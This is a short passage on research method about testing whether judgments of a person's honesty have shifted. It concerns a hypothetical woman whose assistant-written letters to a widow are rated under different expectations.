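Anna's score could rise because the meaning of "honest" has changed, because people apply a lower standard, or because the facts are different. If every widow in 2035 expects an assistant to have written her letters, Anna deceives nobody, and even a person who means by "honest" what people meant in 2021 would give her a better score. The researcher should therefore add a version in which the widow believes that Anna chose every word herself and would be hurt to learn otherwise. If Anna's score in that version is still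 2, people have probably kept the old idea of honesty and applied it to a world with different expectations. If it has risen to 7 there too, either the word or the standard has changed, and the researcher will have to ask people why they think Anna was honest.
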